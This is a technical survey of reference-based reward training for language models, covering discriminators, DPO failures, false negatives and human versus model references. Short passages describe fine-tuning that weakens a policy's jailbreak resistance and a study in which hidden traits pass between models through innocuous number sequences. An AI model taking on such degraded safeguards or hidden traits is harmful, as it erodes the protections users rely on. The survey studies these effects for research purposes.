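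In another test, Fanconi and colleagues inserted one mistake into a correct solution and looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. With a reward model that scores every token, the drop came within one token of the mistake in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, which was 36 to 54 percentage points better than chance. The inserted mistakes were changed numbers and swapped operators, much like those used in training, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of mistakes.

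### Can a reference be too strong for the discriminator?

If the reference's answers are obviously different from the policy's, an online discriminator quickly learns to separate them and then gets little training signal for learning anything else.

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair whose positive scores m points above its negative changes the discriminator in proportion to σ(−m). This is 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, when m is 5. If the discriminator learns that the reference always uses a certain layout and gives it a 5-point lead for that, further training on these pairs does almost nothing to teach it which of the policy's answers are more accurate. Because GAD rescales the scores in each group, it also magnifies whatever small differences remain among the policy's answers, whether they reflect quality or noise.

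GAD narrows the gap before reinforcement learning with a warm-up, which consists of SFT for the policy and early training for the discriminator. Ye and colleagues removed each part in turn for the 7-billion-parameter policy, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Main test | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| SFT only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without warm-up for the policy | 49.7 | 49.7 |
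| GAD without warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without its own warm-up, the policy improved less on the main test. Ye and colleagues say this weakened the training because the discriminator could too easily tell the policy's outputs from the reference's. But this policy had also missed a round of SFT, so the wider gap in quality may not be the whole explanation. The policy still beat SFT on both measures, and on the other test sets it was only 0.3 points behind full GAD.

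Skipping the discriminator's warm-up did more damage. SFT had already brought the policy closer to the reference, but the further training left it no better than SFT alone, and worse on unfamiliar prompts. The discriminator was too weak to distinguish the reference from a policy that already resembled it. The quality of the feedback seems to depend on how hard it is for the discriminator to tell the two sources apart, not just on the gap between them.

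The tests of discriminator size are consistent with this, though the effect is small for the larger policy. Giving the 3-billion-parameter policy a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its average on the other test sets from 47.9 to 46.9, in addition to the drop on the main test already mentioned. Giving the 7-billion-parameter policy a discriminator twice its size lowered its scores only from 50.8 to 50.5 and from 50.0 to 49.9.

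### The same policies with two references

The most direct test would be to train the same policy against references of increasing strength, with everything else unchanged. Ye and colleagues came fairly close by training two Llama policies against both GPT-5-Chat and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Policy and test | Before training | Qwen2.5 14B as reference | GPT-5-Chat as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
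| Llama 3.2 3B, main test | 44.0 | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, other test sets | 46.6 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, main test | 46.9 | 49.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other test sets | 47.6 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The 3-billion-parameter policy did better with GPT-5-Chat on both measures, though it should have suffered most if GPT-5-Chat were too strong for small policies. The larger policy did better with GPT-5-Chat on the main test and worse on the others. The differences are small, and GPT-4o scored the references within two points of each other on the main test. The warm-up for the Qwen2.5 runs also used a learning rate five times as high. This comparison shows no sign of harm from a strong reference, but a moderate effect would probably not have shown up.

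RARO's results on Countdown are stronger evidence that a policy can learn from a much better reference, since its policy could solve hardly any puzzles at first and every reference solution was correct. Learning this way would be much harder with long essays, where the reference might differ from the policy's own essay in dozens of ways.

### When the policy can copy only the appearance

A strong reference may also lead the policy to copy habits that make sense only with the reference's abilities, because a reward for resembling the reference encourages the policy to match it wherever it can. In Christiano's video game example, the program keeps trying to collect stars that only the human can reach.

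Suppose a set of questions is so hard that the policy gets 20% right whatever it does. At first, half of its answers include a warning that it may be mistaken. The reference gets 94% right and rarely includes a warning.

| Answer | Reference | Policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no warning | 90% | 10% | 2.20 |
| Correct, with warning | 4% | 10% | −0.92 |
| Wrong, no warning | 5% | 40% | −2.08 |
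| Wrong, with warning | 1% | 40% | −3.69 |

A warning on a wrong answer helps the reader but lowers the policy's reward by 1.6 points. The policy can't get more questions right, so it can best match the reference's distribution by adding warnings as rarely as the reference does, to one in six of its wrong answers. That would make the policy less useful, because wrong answers without a warning would rise from 40% of all its answers to 67%.

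A weaker reference could be better here. If it got half of these questions wrong but usually said when it was unsure, the policy could learn to handle questions beyond its ability sensibly. A developer could instead keep the strong reference and have it write answers the policy could produce, for example by working in smaller steps or admitting doubt where a weaker model would have reason to.

Reinforcement learning partly answers the mimicry argument because, as explained earlier, it lets the policy ignore much of what it can't do. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a toy reference whose probability distribution over ten outputs has several peaks, and a policy whose distribution can have only one. SFT spread the policy's probability over the whole range, including outputs the reference rarely gave, while GAD concentrated it on a peak the policy could match.

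This helps only if the reference sometimes does something good that the policy can also do. In the example with warnings, that would be admitting doubt, which the reference rarely does. A reference with more varied answers would therefore be safer than one that always takes the approach that suits its own ability.

Clear cases of this are hard to find in the experiments. The bug-fixing policy trained on VARL's discriminator alone copied only the small size of human edits, but the more likely cause is that the discriminator failed to reward correct fixes. The full method, which includes a verifier, did improve the policy's accuracy.

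### References that are better overall but worse in some respect

So far "better" has meant better on average, but a reference that is better on average can still be worse than the policy at something important. Fanconi and colleagues' experiments with damaged answers don't test this case, because they used the damaged answers as negatives and the positives were sound.

Geng and colleagues' safety tests, which measure how well models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse), come closer. Qwen2.5 3B is better than the 1.5B version on most benchmarks but worse at resisting jailbreaks, with an average score of 57.6 against 71.1. DPO with the 3B model's answers as positives raised the Tülu policy's general benchmark average by 6.2 points, but its jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy learned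 from the gap between the two Qwen models, which favored the 1.5B model on jailbreak resistance.

That can't be the only cause, because the other three datasets also lowered resistance. The Llama pairs lowered it to 82.0, even though the larger Llama model was more resistant than the smaller one. Geng and colleagues think the drop was partly caused by the prompts, which all four datasets shared. Still, resistance fell most when the positives came from the less resistant model in the pair.

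When the negatives are the policy's own answers, the reference should be compared with the policy. Qwen2.5 3B scored more than 30 points below the Tülu policy on jailbreaks. If the training prompts had included jailbreaks, a discriminator could have learned to treat compliance as a sign of the reference, and its reward would then have encouraged the policy to comply. This could happen even if the reference scored higher on average. Before training, developers should compare the reference with the policy separately on each quality they care about, and leave out prompts on which the reference is worse.

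## What goes wrong when good policy answers are labelled as negatives?

False negatives are policy answers labelled negative even though they are at least as good as the reference's. Their most direct effect is to shrink the difference in score between good and bad answers.

Suppose a reward model can see only quality, so style can't mislead it, and leave out pairs where the two answers are equally good. If the policy wrote the better answer in a share f of the pairs, the better answer is the positive in the other 1 − f. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when σ(r_better − r_worse) equals 1 − f, which gives

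r_better − r_worse = ln((1 − f)/f).

| Share of pairs the policy wins (f) | Score difference learned | How much using quality lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.85 | 0.08 |

The reward model ranks answers correctly as long as the policy wins fewer than half the pairs. At one half, quality no longer predicts the label. Above one half, the reward model scores better answers lower, so training makes the policy worse. Below one half, the wrong labels still shrink the gap between the scores of better and worse answers, but the version of GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation corrects for this. Geng and colleagues' source labels, for example, worked well for DPO even though about one in five was wrong.

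False negatives also make the reward model more likely to rely on style, a less obvious problem that the last column shows. A style cue that identifies the reference in 90% of pairs lowers the loss by 0.37 at every value of f. Quality is just as useful as that cue for predicting the label at f = 0.1, but less than a quarter as useful at f = 0.3.

### Why a weak policy still writes good negatives

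The share of false negatives varies from prompt to prompt, and an average can hide this. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard:

| Prompts | Policy correct | Reference correct | Both correct | Only the policy correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 98% | 88% | 2% |
| Hard | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |

Overall, the reference answers 89% of prompts correctly and the policy 50%, so half of the negatives are correct answers. Nine in ten of these correct negatives come from the easy prompts.

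The policy is right and the reference wrong in only 2% of pairs. Far more often, both are right, and the reward model can't learn anything about correctness from those pairs. It can lower its loss on them only by using other differences, such as length or phrasing. A developer who knows roughly how often the policy succeeds on each prompt could therefore improve the data by leaving out the easiest prompts.

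Even an answer that is correctly labelled as a negative usually gets a lot right. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at the eighth step, its first seven steps are sound, and the reference may share several of them. A reward model can handle this in principle, because whatever the two answers share cancels out when their scores are compared. The policy's update is less precise because GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same credit. A low score therefore makes the seven good steps less likely along with the mistake. Other answers in the group can offset this if they contain the same steps without the mistake.

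DPO trains on pairs of answers rather than groups. Token by token, it raises the probability of the chosen answer (the reference) and lowers that of the rejected answer (the policy's). These effects cancel where the two answers begin with the same words. Once the answers diverge, DPO lowers the probability of the policy's wording of a correct step, even if the reference makes the same step in different words.

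### Training on the pairs without a reward model

Cai and colleagues tested DPO on such pairs as a baseline for RARO. They started from an SFT-trained policy and ran three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote one new answer to every question, and DPO trained it to prefer the expert's answer. The table gives accuracy on the DeepMath problems, and each figure has a standard error of about two points.

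| Policy size | Untrained | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 33.2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 36.5% | 32.8% |

Even in its best round, the largest policy scored about seven points below the untrained model. SFT accounts for about two points of that drop and DPO for the other five. On Countdown, accuracy was almost unchanged after one round but fell to about 32% in the next two rounds. The poetry results were erratic. The 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate against published poets rose from 2.3% to 6.6% by the third round. But the smallest policy's quality score fell from 53.7 to 10.3 out of 100 in the second round.

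False negatives are an obvious possible cause. The 7-billion-parameter policy had an accuracy of 42% after SFT, so about four in ten of its first-round answers were probably right, and DPO trained it to avoid all of these correct answers.

The format of the DeepMath data makes this explanation less convincing. Cai and colleagues discarded the example reasoning and used only the final answers as demonstrations, so a policy fine-tuned on them would probably also reply with little more than a final answer. If that answer was correct, it would often have been identical to the expert's, and the chosen and rejected terms in the DPO loss would have cancelled out. Much of the damage may therefore have come from pairs in which the policy's answer was wrong and was correctly labelled as the negative.

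### Where the lost probability goes

DPO can harm a model even when every label is correct. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the training loss falls steadily while the preferred answers become less probable. Geng and colleagues saw this in the two failed pairings described earlier, which involved a 72-billion-parameter model.

Suppose a policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time, a particular wrong answer 40%, and other wrong answers 20%. After DPO trains it to prefer the correct answer to that wrong one, the figures are 30%, 5% and 65%. The loss has fallen because the correct answer is now six times as likely as the rejected one. But the policy is right less often, because the probability that both answers lost went to other wrong answers.

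The effect is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning. *Unintentional Unalignment* reports catastrophic cases even when the model was trained on a single prompt with one-token answers.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell sharply after DPO, on test data as well as training data. An important cause, according to the paper, is that the two answers are similar in meaning. Two short final answers to the same math problem, such as "x = 3" and "x = 5", are very similar, so the same effect, likelihood displacement, could well explain the losses on DeepMath. Checking this would require comparing the probabilities of the expert answers before and after DPO.

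### Why did the same pairing do no harm in PARED?

Wiliński and colleagues also ran DPO as a baseline, with GPT-5.1's answers as chosen and saved answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy as rejected. The DPO model won only 46.9% of comparisons with the original instruction-tuned model when training started from that model, and 82.0% when it started from the SFT model.

It would be easy to conclude that DPO works only after SFT, but SFT alone already won 79.0%. DPO therefore added three points, and the confidence intervals overlap. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, with 47.1% when DPO started from the original model and 54.2% when it started from the SFT model, which had scored 50.1% by itself. (Gemma's rejected answers also came from Qwen2.5, so they were not its own.)

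The 46.9% probably means DPO barely changed the model. The judge's verdict changed with the order of the two answers in 344 of 800 cases, compared with 139 for the SFT model, as we would expect if the two answers were often nearly the same. DPO ran for only 250 steps, with a learning rate about 600 times lower than in SFT. Its β, which controls how strongly DPO keeps the policy close to its starting point, was 0.5, compared with 0.1 in Cai and colleagues' experiment. Each of their rounds on DeepMath would also have taken about 800 steps, so their policies had much more opportunity to go wrong.

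The labels in PARED were probably also more accurate, because GPT-5.1's answers must usually have been better. It had special instructions for adult or child users and was competing with a small open model. The measures of success also differed. A judge can reward a suitable tone, which a policy can learn from examples, whereas DeepMath requires the correct answer. Neither group varied these factors separately, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

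SFT may still help DPO in one respect, because after SFT the policy might already give answers like the reference's. Without SFT, the model is extremely unlikely to produce a given GPT-5.1 answer of several hundred tokens, and this would remain true even if training made that answer a thousand times more likely. DPO can easily make answers like the rejected one rarer, since the model produced it, but little ensures that better answers replace them.

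Likelihood displacement is less of a concern with a separate reward model. Its scores don't have to add up to one, so raising one answer's score need not lower another's. The false negatives remain, though, and researchers have tried several ways to deal with them.

### Treating the policy's answers as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that an imitation learner's attempts should not count as negatives, because some of them are successes. The share of successes also grows as training goes on. A classifier can learn from such data if the developer knows roughly what share of it is good.

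Let η be the share of the policy's answers that are good. Write L₊ for a classifier's average loss on a set of answers when they are all labelled good, and L₋ for its loss when they are all labelled bad. Ideally, the classifier would minimise

η L₊(good answers) + (1 − η) L₋(bad answers).

There is no set of known bad answers, but the policy's answers are a mixture of good and bad, so

L₋(policy) = η L₋(good answers) + (1 − η) L₋(bad answers).

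Subtracting the first term on the right leaves the missing part of the ideal loss. If the reference's answers stand in for the good ones, the loss becomes

η L₊(reference) + [L₋(policy) − η L₋(reference)].

For example, suppose the reference is always right, the policy is right 60% of the time, and the discriminator can distinguish answers only by correctness. An ordinary discriminator gives correct answers a score of 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625, because 60% of the negatives are correct too. With η = 0.6, the subtraction removes all the correct negatives, and the score of correct answers rises to 1. If the developer sets η to 0.3, the subtraction removes only half of them, and the score is 0.5.

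The part in square brackets estimates a loss on bad answers, so its true value can't be negative. A neural network can still push the estimate below zero by memorising the reference's answers. When the estimate falls below a small tolerance, Xu and Denil reverse that part of the update, which discourages the discriminator from separating the two sources perfectly.

The experiments compared this method with ordinary adversarial imitation on three simulated robot tasks, using 50 to 200 demonstrations. Both methods came close to the expert at walking. At lifting an object, the new method learned faster and performed better than the ordinary one, ending close to the expert. It also performed much better at stacking cubes, though it fell short of the best possible performance.

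In the lifting task, the ordinary discriminator gradually stopped recognising expert demonstrations it had not trained on, a sign that it had memorised the ones it had. The new discriminator kept recognising them, and it classed more of the policy's attempts as successes when the policy improved.

The method depends on choosing η well. When η was too low, the discriminator tended to class everything as failure, and when it was too high, everything as success. In a search, 0.5 worked best for lifting. Xu and Denil kept η fixed during training, though they point out that it should rise as the policy improves. With a language model, η would also need to vary by prompt. In the earlier example, it would be 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones. A developer could estimate these values by having someone grade a small sample of answers.

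A harder problem is that η fixes how many of the policy's answers should count as good, but not which ones. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which answers count as good depends on the classifier's own tendencies. A discriminator for text might count the answers with headings as good, because they look most like the reference's. Their method still beat ordinary adversarial imitation when they gave the irrelevant objects in the lifting task different shapes in the demonstrations, so that a discriminator could easily identify the source. That offers some reassurance, but a few odd shapes are a much simpler difference than the many habits that distinguish two language models.

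They also suggest adding a set of known failures to the loss. For language models, these could include answers that fail a verifier and reference answers with deliberately added mistakes.

### Having a judge label each pair

A more direct remedy is to have a judge compare the two answers and label them by quality instead of by source. When the judge prefers the policy's answer, the developer can discard the pair or swap its labels. Swapping is better if the judge is reliable, because discarding leaves the reference's answer as the positive in every remaining pair, and the reference's style still predicts the label perfectly. If the judge prefers the policy's answer in 30% of pairs and the developer swaps those labels, the reference's style predicts the label only 70% of the time.

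The judge's mistakes then become label errors, and judging every new pair during training takes far more work than using known labels. If the judge is good enough, the developer could skip the discriminator and use the judge's scores as the reward.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares that option with GAD's discriminator. The policy was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and GPT-5.2 was both the reference and the judge. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the policy scored 24.2% before training, 27.5% after training with GAD's discriminator, and 62.5% after training with GPT-5.2 grading each answer as a whole.

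The labels explain only part of this large difference. GPT-5.2 is strong at mathematics and applied that ability to every answer, while GAD's discriminator had to learn from labelled text. Also, Ye and colleagues had developed GAD for general chat. On Hong and colleagues' science and medical benchmarks, neither method changed the policy's score by more than about one point.

### Turning the differences into a rubric

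Hong and colleagues' own method, ROPD (Rubric-based On-Policy Distillation), still contrasts reference and policy answers, but does not label either set as good or bad. Each prompt goes through four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 reads four reference answers and eight new policy answers, and writes a rubric of 4 to 12 criteria, with a weight for each.
2. In a separate step, it checks each policy answer against each criterion. It does not see the reference answers or know who wrote the answer it is checking.
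3. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.
4. GRPO updates the policy.

Under a rubric, a policy answer that meets every criterion gets full marks even if it barely resembles the reference, and an answer with a mistake still gets credit for its good steps. In one example, the task is to find an n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. No such n exists, because the expression is always odd. One policy answer factorised the expression correctly but missed this general argument, while another invented a derivation and guessed 337. They scored 0.77 and 0.23 under the rubric, compared with 0.70 and 0.55 when each answer was graded as a whole.

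Hong and colleagues also varied what GPT-5.2 saw when it wrote the rubric.

| Source of the reward | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 grades the whole answer, with no rubric | 62.5% |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 60.8% |
| Rubric from the prompt and reference answers | 61.4% |
| Rubric from the prompt and policy answers | 62.3% |
| Rubric from the prompt and both sets (ROPD) | 65.0% |
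| ROPD with one reference answer instead of four | 47.1% |
| ROPD with the source of each answer revealed during checking | 61.8% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained policy evidently came from having GPT-5.2 grade the answers, since a rubric written without seeing any answers already reached 60.8%. Contrasting the two sets may have added a few points, but the exam has only 30 problems, so small differences are uncertain. The drop when the checker knew who wrote each answer is also uncertain, though we would expect it if that knowledge biased the checker's grading.

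Using a single reference answer scored about 15 points worse than using none, which is too large a gap to dismiss in this way. Hong and colleagues argue that criteria based on one solution can depend on its particular approach and so penalise other valid approaches. In effect, such a rubric brings back false negatives. GAD and RARO may have the same problem, because both train on one reference answer per prompt.

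A further test compared the rubric's scores with the probabilities a stronger model assigned to the policy's answers. The rubric scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 90% of the time, while the stronger model's probabilities did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. This result doesn't apply directly to a discriminator, which estimates a ratio of probabilities rather than the reference's probability alone, but it does show that correct answers can be very unlike what a stronger model would write.

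ROPD's main drawback is the amount of grading. Scoring eight answers on up to 12 criteria takes as many as 96 checks per prompt, in addition to writing the rubric. The policy can also learn any mistaken standards that GPT-5.2 writes into the criteria.

### Leaving correctness to a verifier

VARL appears to take the opposite approach. Damani and colleagues train its discriminator only on policy answers that pass the verifier, so every negative is a correct answer if the verifier is sound.

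Multiplying the two rewards limits the damage, because a correct answer always ranks above a wrong one. But training can still make a correct answer less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with discriminator outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. The second correct answer's reward of 0.1 is below the average of 0.125, so GRPO makes that answer slightly less likely.

The verifier also can't prevent false negatives when an answer is better in a way it doesn't check. If the policy fixes a bug more cleanly than the human programmer did, its fix is still labelled as a negative even though it passes the unit tests.

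## Are human experts or stronger models the better reference?

The number of good policy answers used as negatives depends on who wrote the positives. A small policy can learn plenty from both human experts and larger models. The choice is harder for the strongest policies because they already match or beat professionals at much of the written work that researchers have tested, and their developers may have no stronger model to use.

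### Many of the "experts" were models

In this literature, an "expert demonstration" is often another model's answer. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote Wiliński and colleagues' demonstrations for PARED, and GPT-5 solved the Countdown puzzles for RARO. Damani and colleagues put "human demonstrations" in their title, but o4-mini wrote the demonstrations for the test in which they used a flawed verifier. People wrote the poems used for RARO and the bug fixes and stories used for VARL.

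Results with human references are more mixed than results with model references. With models as references, GAD and RARO on Countdown both improved their policies with no other source of reward. With human references, RARO improved the policy's poems a lot, but VARL's discriminator alone did little to improve accuracy on bug fixing or the win rate on stories. The tasks were so different, though, that the kind of reference may have had little effect on these results. None of these papers compares human and model answers as references for the same policy on the same prompts.

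### Cost and coverage

Expert work is expensive when somebody has to do it from scratch. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, estimated the cost for 220 tasks. The experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, or $361 at the median wage for their occupations. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, 474 times less. At these prices, 10,000 demonstrations would cost $3.6 million from experts and $7,600 from GPT-5. The real difference is probably larger, because the experts had an average of 14 years' experience and would normally earn more than the median.

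Most training prompts need much less than seven hours' work, and answers from an archive cost almost nothing. But an archive has no answers to new prompts, so Cai and colleagues had to fit RARO's prompts to existing poems. A model can answer the prompts users actually send and tailor its answers, as GPT-5.1 did for adults and children in PARED. It can also answer each prompt several times, which helped a great deal in Hong and colleagues' experiments with rubrics, while hiring four experts for every prompt would rarely be affordable.

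### Errors and consistency

A single model is usually more consistent than a group of people. This makes its tendencies easier to learn from one answer per prompt, but its mistakes are also consistent.

Suppose a stronger model always gives the same outdated dose for a drug, while 5% of doctors give it and the policy gives it 20% of the time. With the model as the reference, the outdated dose has a log ratio of log(1.00/0.20) = 1.61, so training makes it more common. With the doctors as the reference, the log ratio is log(0.05/0.20) = −1.39, so training makes it rarer. The doctors are the better reference here because they make different mistakes, and they would be no better than the model if they had all learned from the same old guideline.

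Developers can filter out a model's errors when a program can check the answers, as in RARO's Countdown data. For medical advice or a legal memo, an expert has to read the answer. Archives of human writing need filtering too. VARL, for example, used only highly rated Reddit stories.

### How easily style gives the source away

A discriminator could probably recognise either kind of reference. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to hide which work came from a model, but suspect graders could sometimes tell. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. In PARED, eight features were enough to distinguish GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B fairly reliably, though both are OpenAI models.

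Human experts don't share a style that a discriminator could learn to recognize, but every negative comes from the same policy, so the discriminator can learn the policy's habits instead. Suppose the policy uses em dashes in 80% of its answers and people use them in 20%. An answer without em dashes then scores 1.39, and an answer with them scores −1.39. If the reference were a model that also used em dashes in 80% of its answers, they would make no difference to the score.

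Whether this is a problem depends on the task. Sounding less like a machine is part of the aim in a story, and VARL's discriminator helped by keeping the policy's stories from all taking on the same ominous tone. In medical advice, punctuation distracts from whether the advice is right.

### Where do human experts still do better?

Summarisation was an early case in which human-written text stopped being better than a model's. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) trained models on people's judgements of pairs of summaries. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model about ten times larger, which had only gone through SFT, 43% of the time. If a developer had used the human summaries as positives, 61% of the labels would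 have been wrong for the first model and 43% for the second. But the human writers were ordinary Reddit users, so the result is more a reason for caution about using archived text than about using experts.

GDPval compares models with people who have much more expertise. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, and professionals built the tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a human and a model. Of the seven models in the original 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives much higher figures for newer models.

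| Policy | Policy wins or ties | Expert wins | Wrong labels if 10% of pairs are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% | 83% |

The "wins or ties" column gives the share of policy answers that would be false negatives if the experts' work served as the positives. The share of labels that are backwards would be smaller, because a tie has no right label. The research organisation Epoch AI says the public leaderboard lists wins separately, but OpenAI's announcement combines them with ties. The last column therefore assumes that 10% of pairs are ties and excludes them, as in the previous section's calculation.

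The exact number of ties hardly matters for GPT-5.5, because ties would have to make up about 70% of all comparisons for the expert's work to be better as often as it was worse. A reward model trained to prefer the expert's work would learn to prefer the worse answer, if it learned anything about quality at all. The newest models may be further ahead, but the news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

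Experts are a much better reference when the policy is weaker. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GPT-4o has a win rate of 12.5% against experts, so if the labels always preferred the expert, only about one in eight would be wrong. Most of the policies in this literature have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and are probably weaker than GPT-4o at this kind of work.

Even when a label is correct, the difference in quality can be small. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, and in 23% they thought GPT-5's work was better. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time in general, so some of the measured wins and losses depend on who graded them.

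In 2025, the experts' lead also varied by format. On plain-text tasks, GPT-5 won 22% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 won 14%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). On PDFs, Claude won 46%. Most discriminators are trained on plain text, so this was encouraging for human references, although the text tasks also came from different occupations. Models also did worse on longer tasks, and GPT-5 struggled when the prompt left out context it had to work out itself. It isn't clear from the overall 2026 figures whether any of these leads have survived. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people.

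Models score low on some harder tests, but that does not establish that experts would do better. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* a top score of 12% on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They and a colleague reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later the same month. To know whether chip designers would make a good reference for such a model, a developer would need to have them attempt the same tasks.

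### Physicians and models on health questions

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, tested experts as writers and as editors. GPT-4.1 scored answers to health questions for accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities, and agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, while answers that physicians wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians.

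A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a workspace designed for clinicians, while Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. About a third of the conversations came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, which should have helped the human side, if anything.

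Average scores don't show how often one answer beats the other, so they don't give the share of wrong labels. For a rough estimate, suppose the score difference between two answers to the same question is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the physicians' answers were used as positives, about 40% of the labels would then be wrong for Grok 4.2, 56% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for the clinicians' version. A smaller standard deviation would move all three figures further from 50%.

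These results may understate what physicians can contribute. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explains that physicians also wrote the rubrics that define a good answer. A doctor may know everything on a rubric but lose points for leaving some of it out of a short reply when the rubric rewards completeness. The results also fit Sun and van der Schaar's point that people are better at judging answers than at writing them. Experts may still be valuable as judges after their own answers have stopped being useful as positive examples.

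### What the policy inherits besides skill

A model reference passes on its weaknesses along with its skill, even when it is better than the policy at everything. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that a student model trained to match a teacher's probabilities can remain a fixed distance from the best possible student, even when the teacher outperforms every student. Changing the weight of the KL penalty doesn't remove the problem.

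Copying a better model can be a mistake when the student can't use all of its methods. Suppose the teacher solves 90% of problems with a method that the student can't use, and on the rest uses a quick method twice as often as a careful one. The student gets 60% of problems right with the careful method and 30% with the quick one. Matching the teacher as closely as possible means minimising KL(q‖p), where q is the student's distribution and p is the teacher's. A student that does this copies the two-to-one preference and gets 40% of problems right, whereas it would get 60% by always using the careful method.

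Hu and colleagues did not study learned reward models, but training on an ideal discriminator's log-ratio reward lowers the same divergence, so it should have the same problem.

The remedy is to correct the teacher before the student copies it. At a random point in one of the teacher's answers, the algorithm takes the teacher's next token and an alternative from the student. It continues the answer from one of the two, has a verifier score the result, and uses the score to adjust a copy of the teacher. The student then learns from this corrected copy on prompts that have no verifier. The guarantee applies to a simplified class of models and assumes that corrections carry over from prompts with a verifier to prompts without one. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out human experts and most commercial models.

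A model can inherit traits from another model through training data that shows no visible sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. The effect generally did not appear when the two models came from different base models. The experiments used SFT, so they do not show that a discriminator's reward would pass on such traits. That reward conveys much less information than SFT data, only a score for each answer that the policy wrote itself. If it did pass them on, Sun and van der Schaar's design might be the riskiest, because it takes the positives from the policy's own family to avoid differences in style.

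Inherited habits can also make a method look better than it is. Hong and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as both the reference and the judge, and GPT-4o judged the GAD policies that learned from GPT-5-Chat. If a judge scores the style of its own developer's models higher, part of the measured improvement could come from imitating that style. Wiliński and colleagues reduced this risk by having Google's Gemini judge policies trained on GPT-5.1's answers.

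### Which reference suits which task?

Human references make the most sense when the task includes working the way a person would. For example, a programmer wants a small fix that is easy to review, and readers want stories that differ from one another. Human references also suit tasks where experts are clearly ahead of the policy and an archive of their work already exists. However, Damani and colleagues found that SFT on the human-written Reddit stories lowered the policy's win rate, because its stories lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops.

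A stronger model is the better reference for most small policies, especially for general chat, advice for a particular audience and problems whose answers a program can check. It is cheap, can respond to any prompt and is usually much better than the policy.

A developer of the strongest model can't use this approach directly, but could give the same model more help and use its answers as the reference. The clinicians' workspace raised GPT-5.4's score by 11 points. Under the same assumption about the spread of scores, about 36% of the labels would be wrong if those answers were used as positives for plain GPT-5.4, compared with 56% for the physicians' answers. GPT-5.4's answers with and without the workspace would also share many stylistic habits, so the discriminator would have fewer shortcuts.

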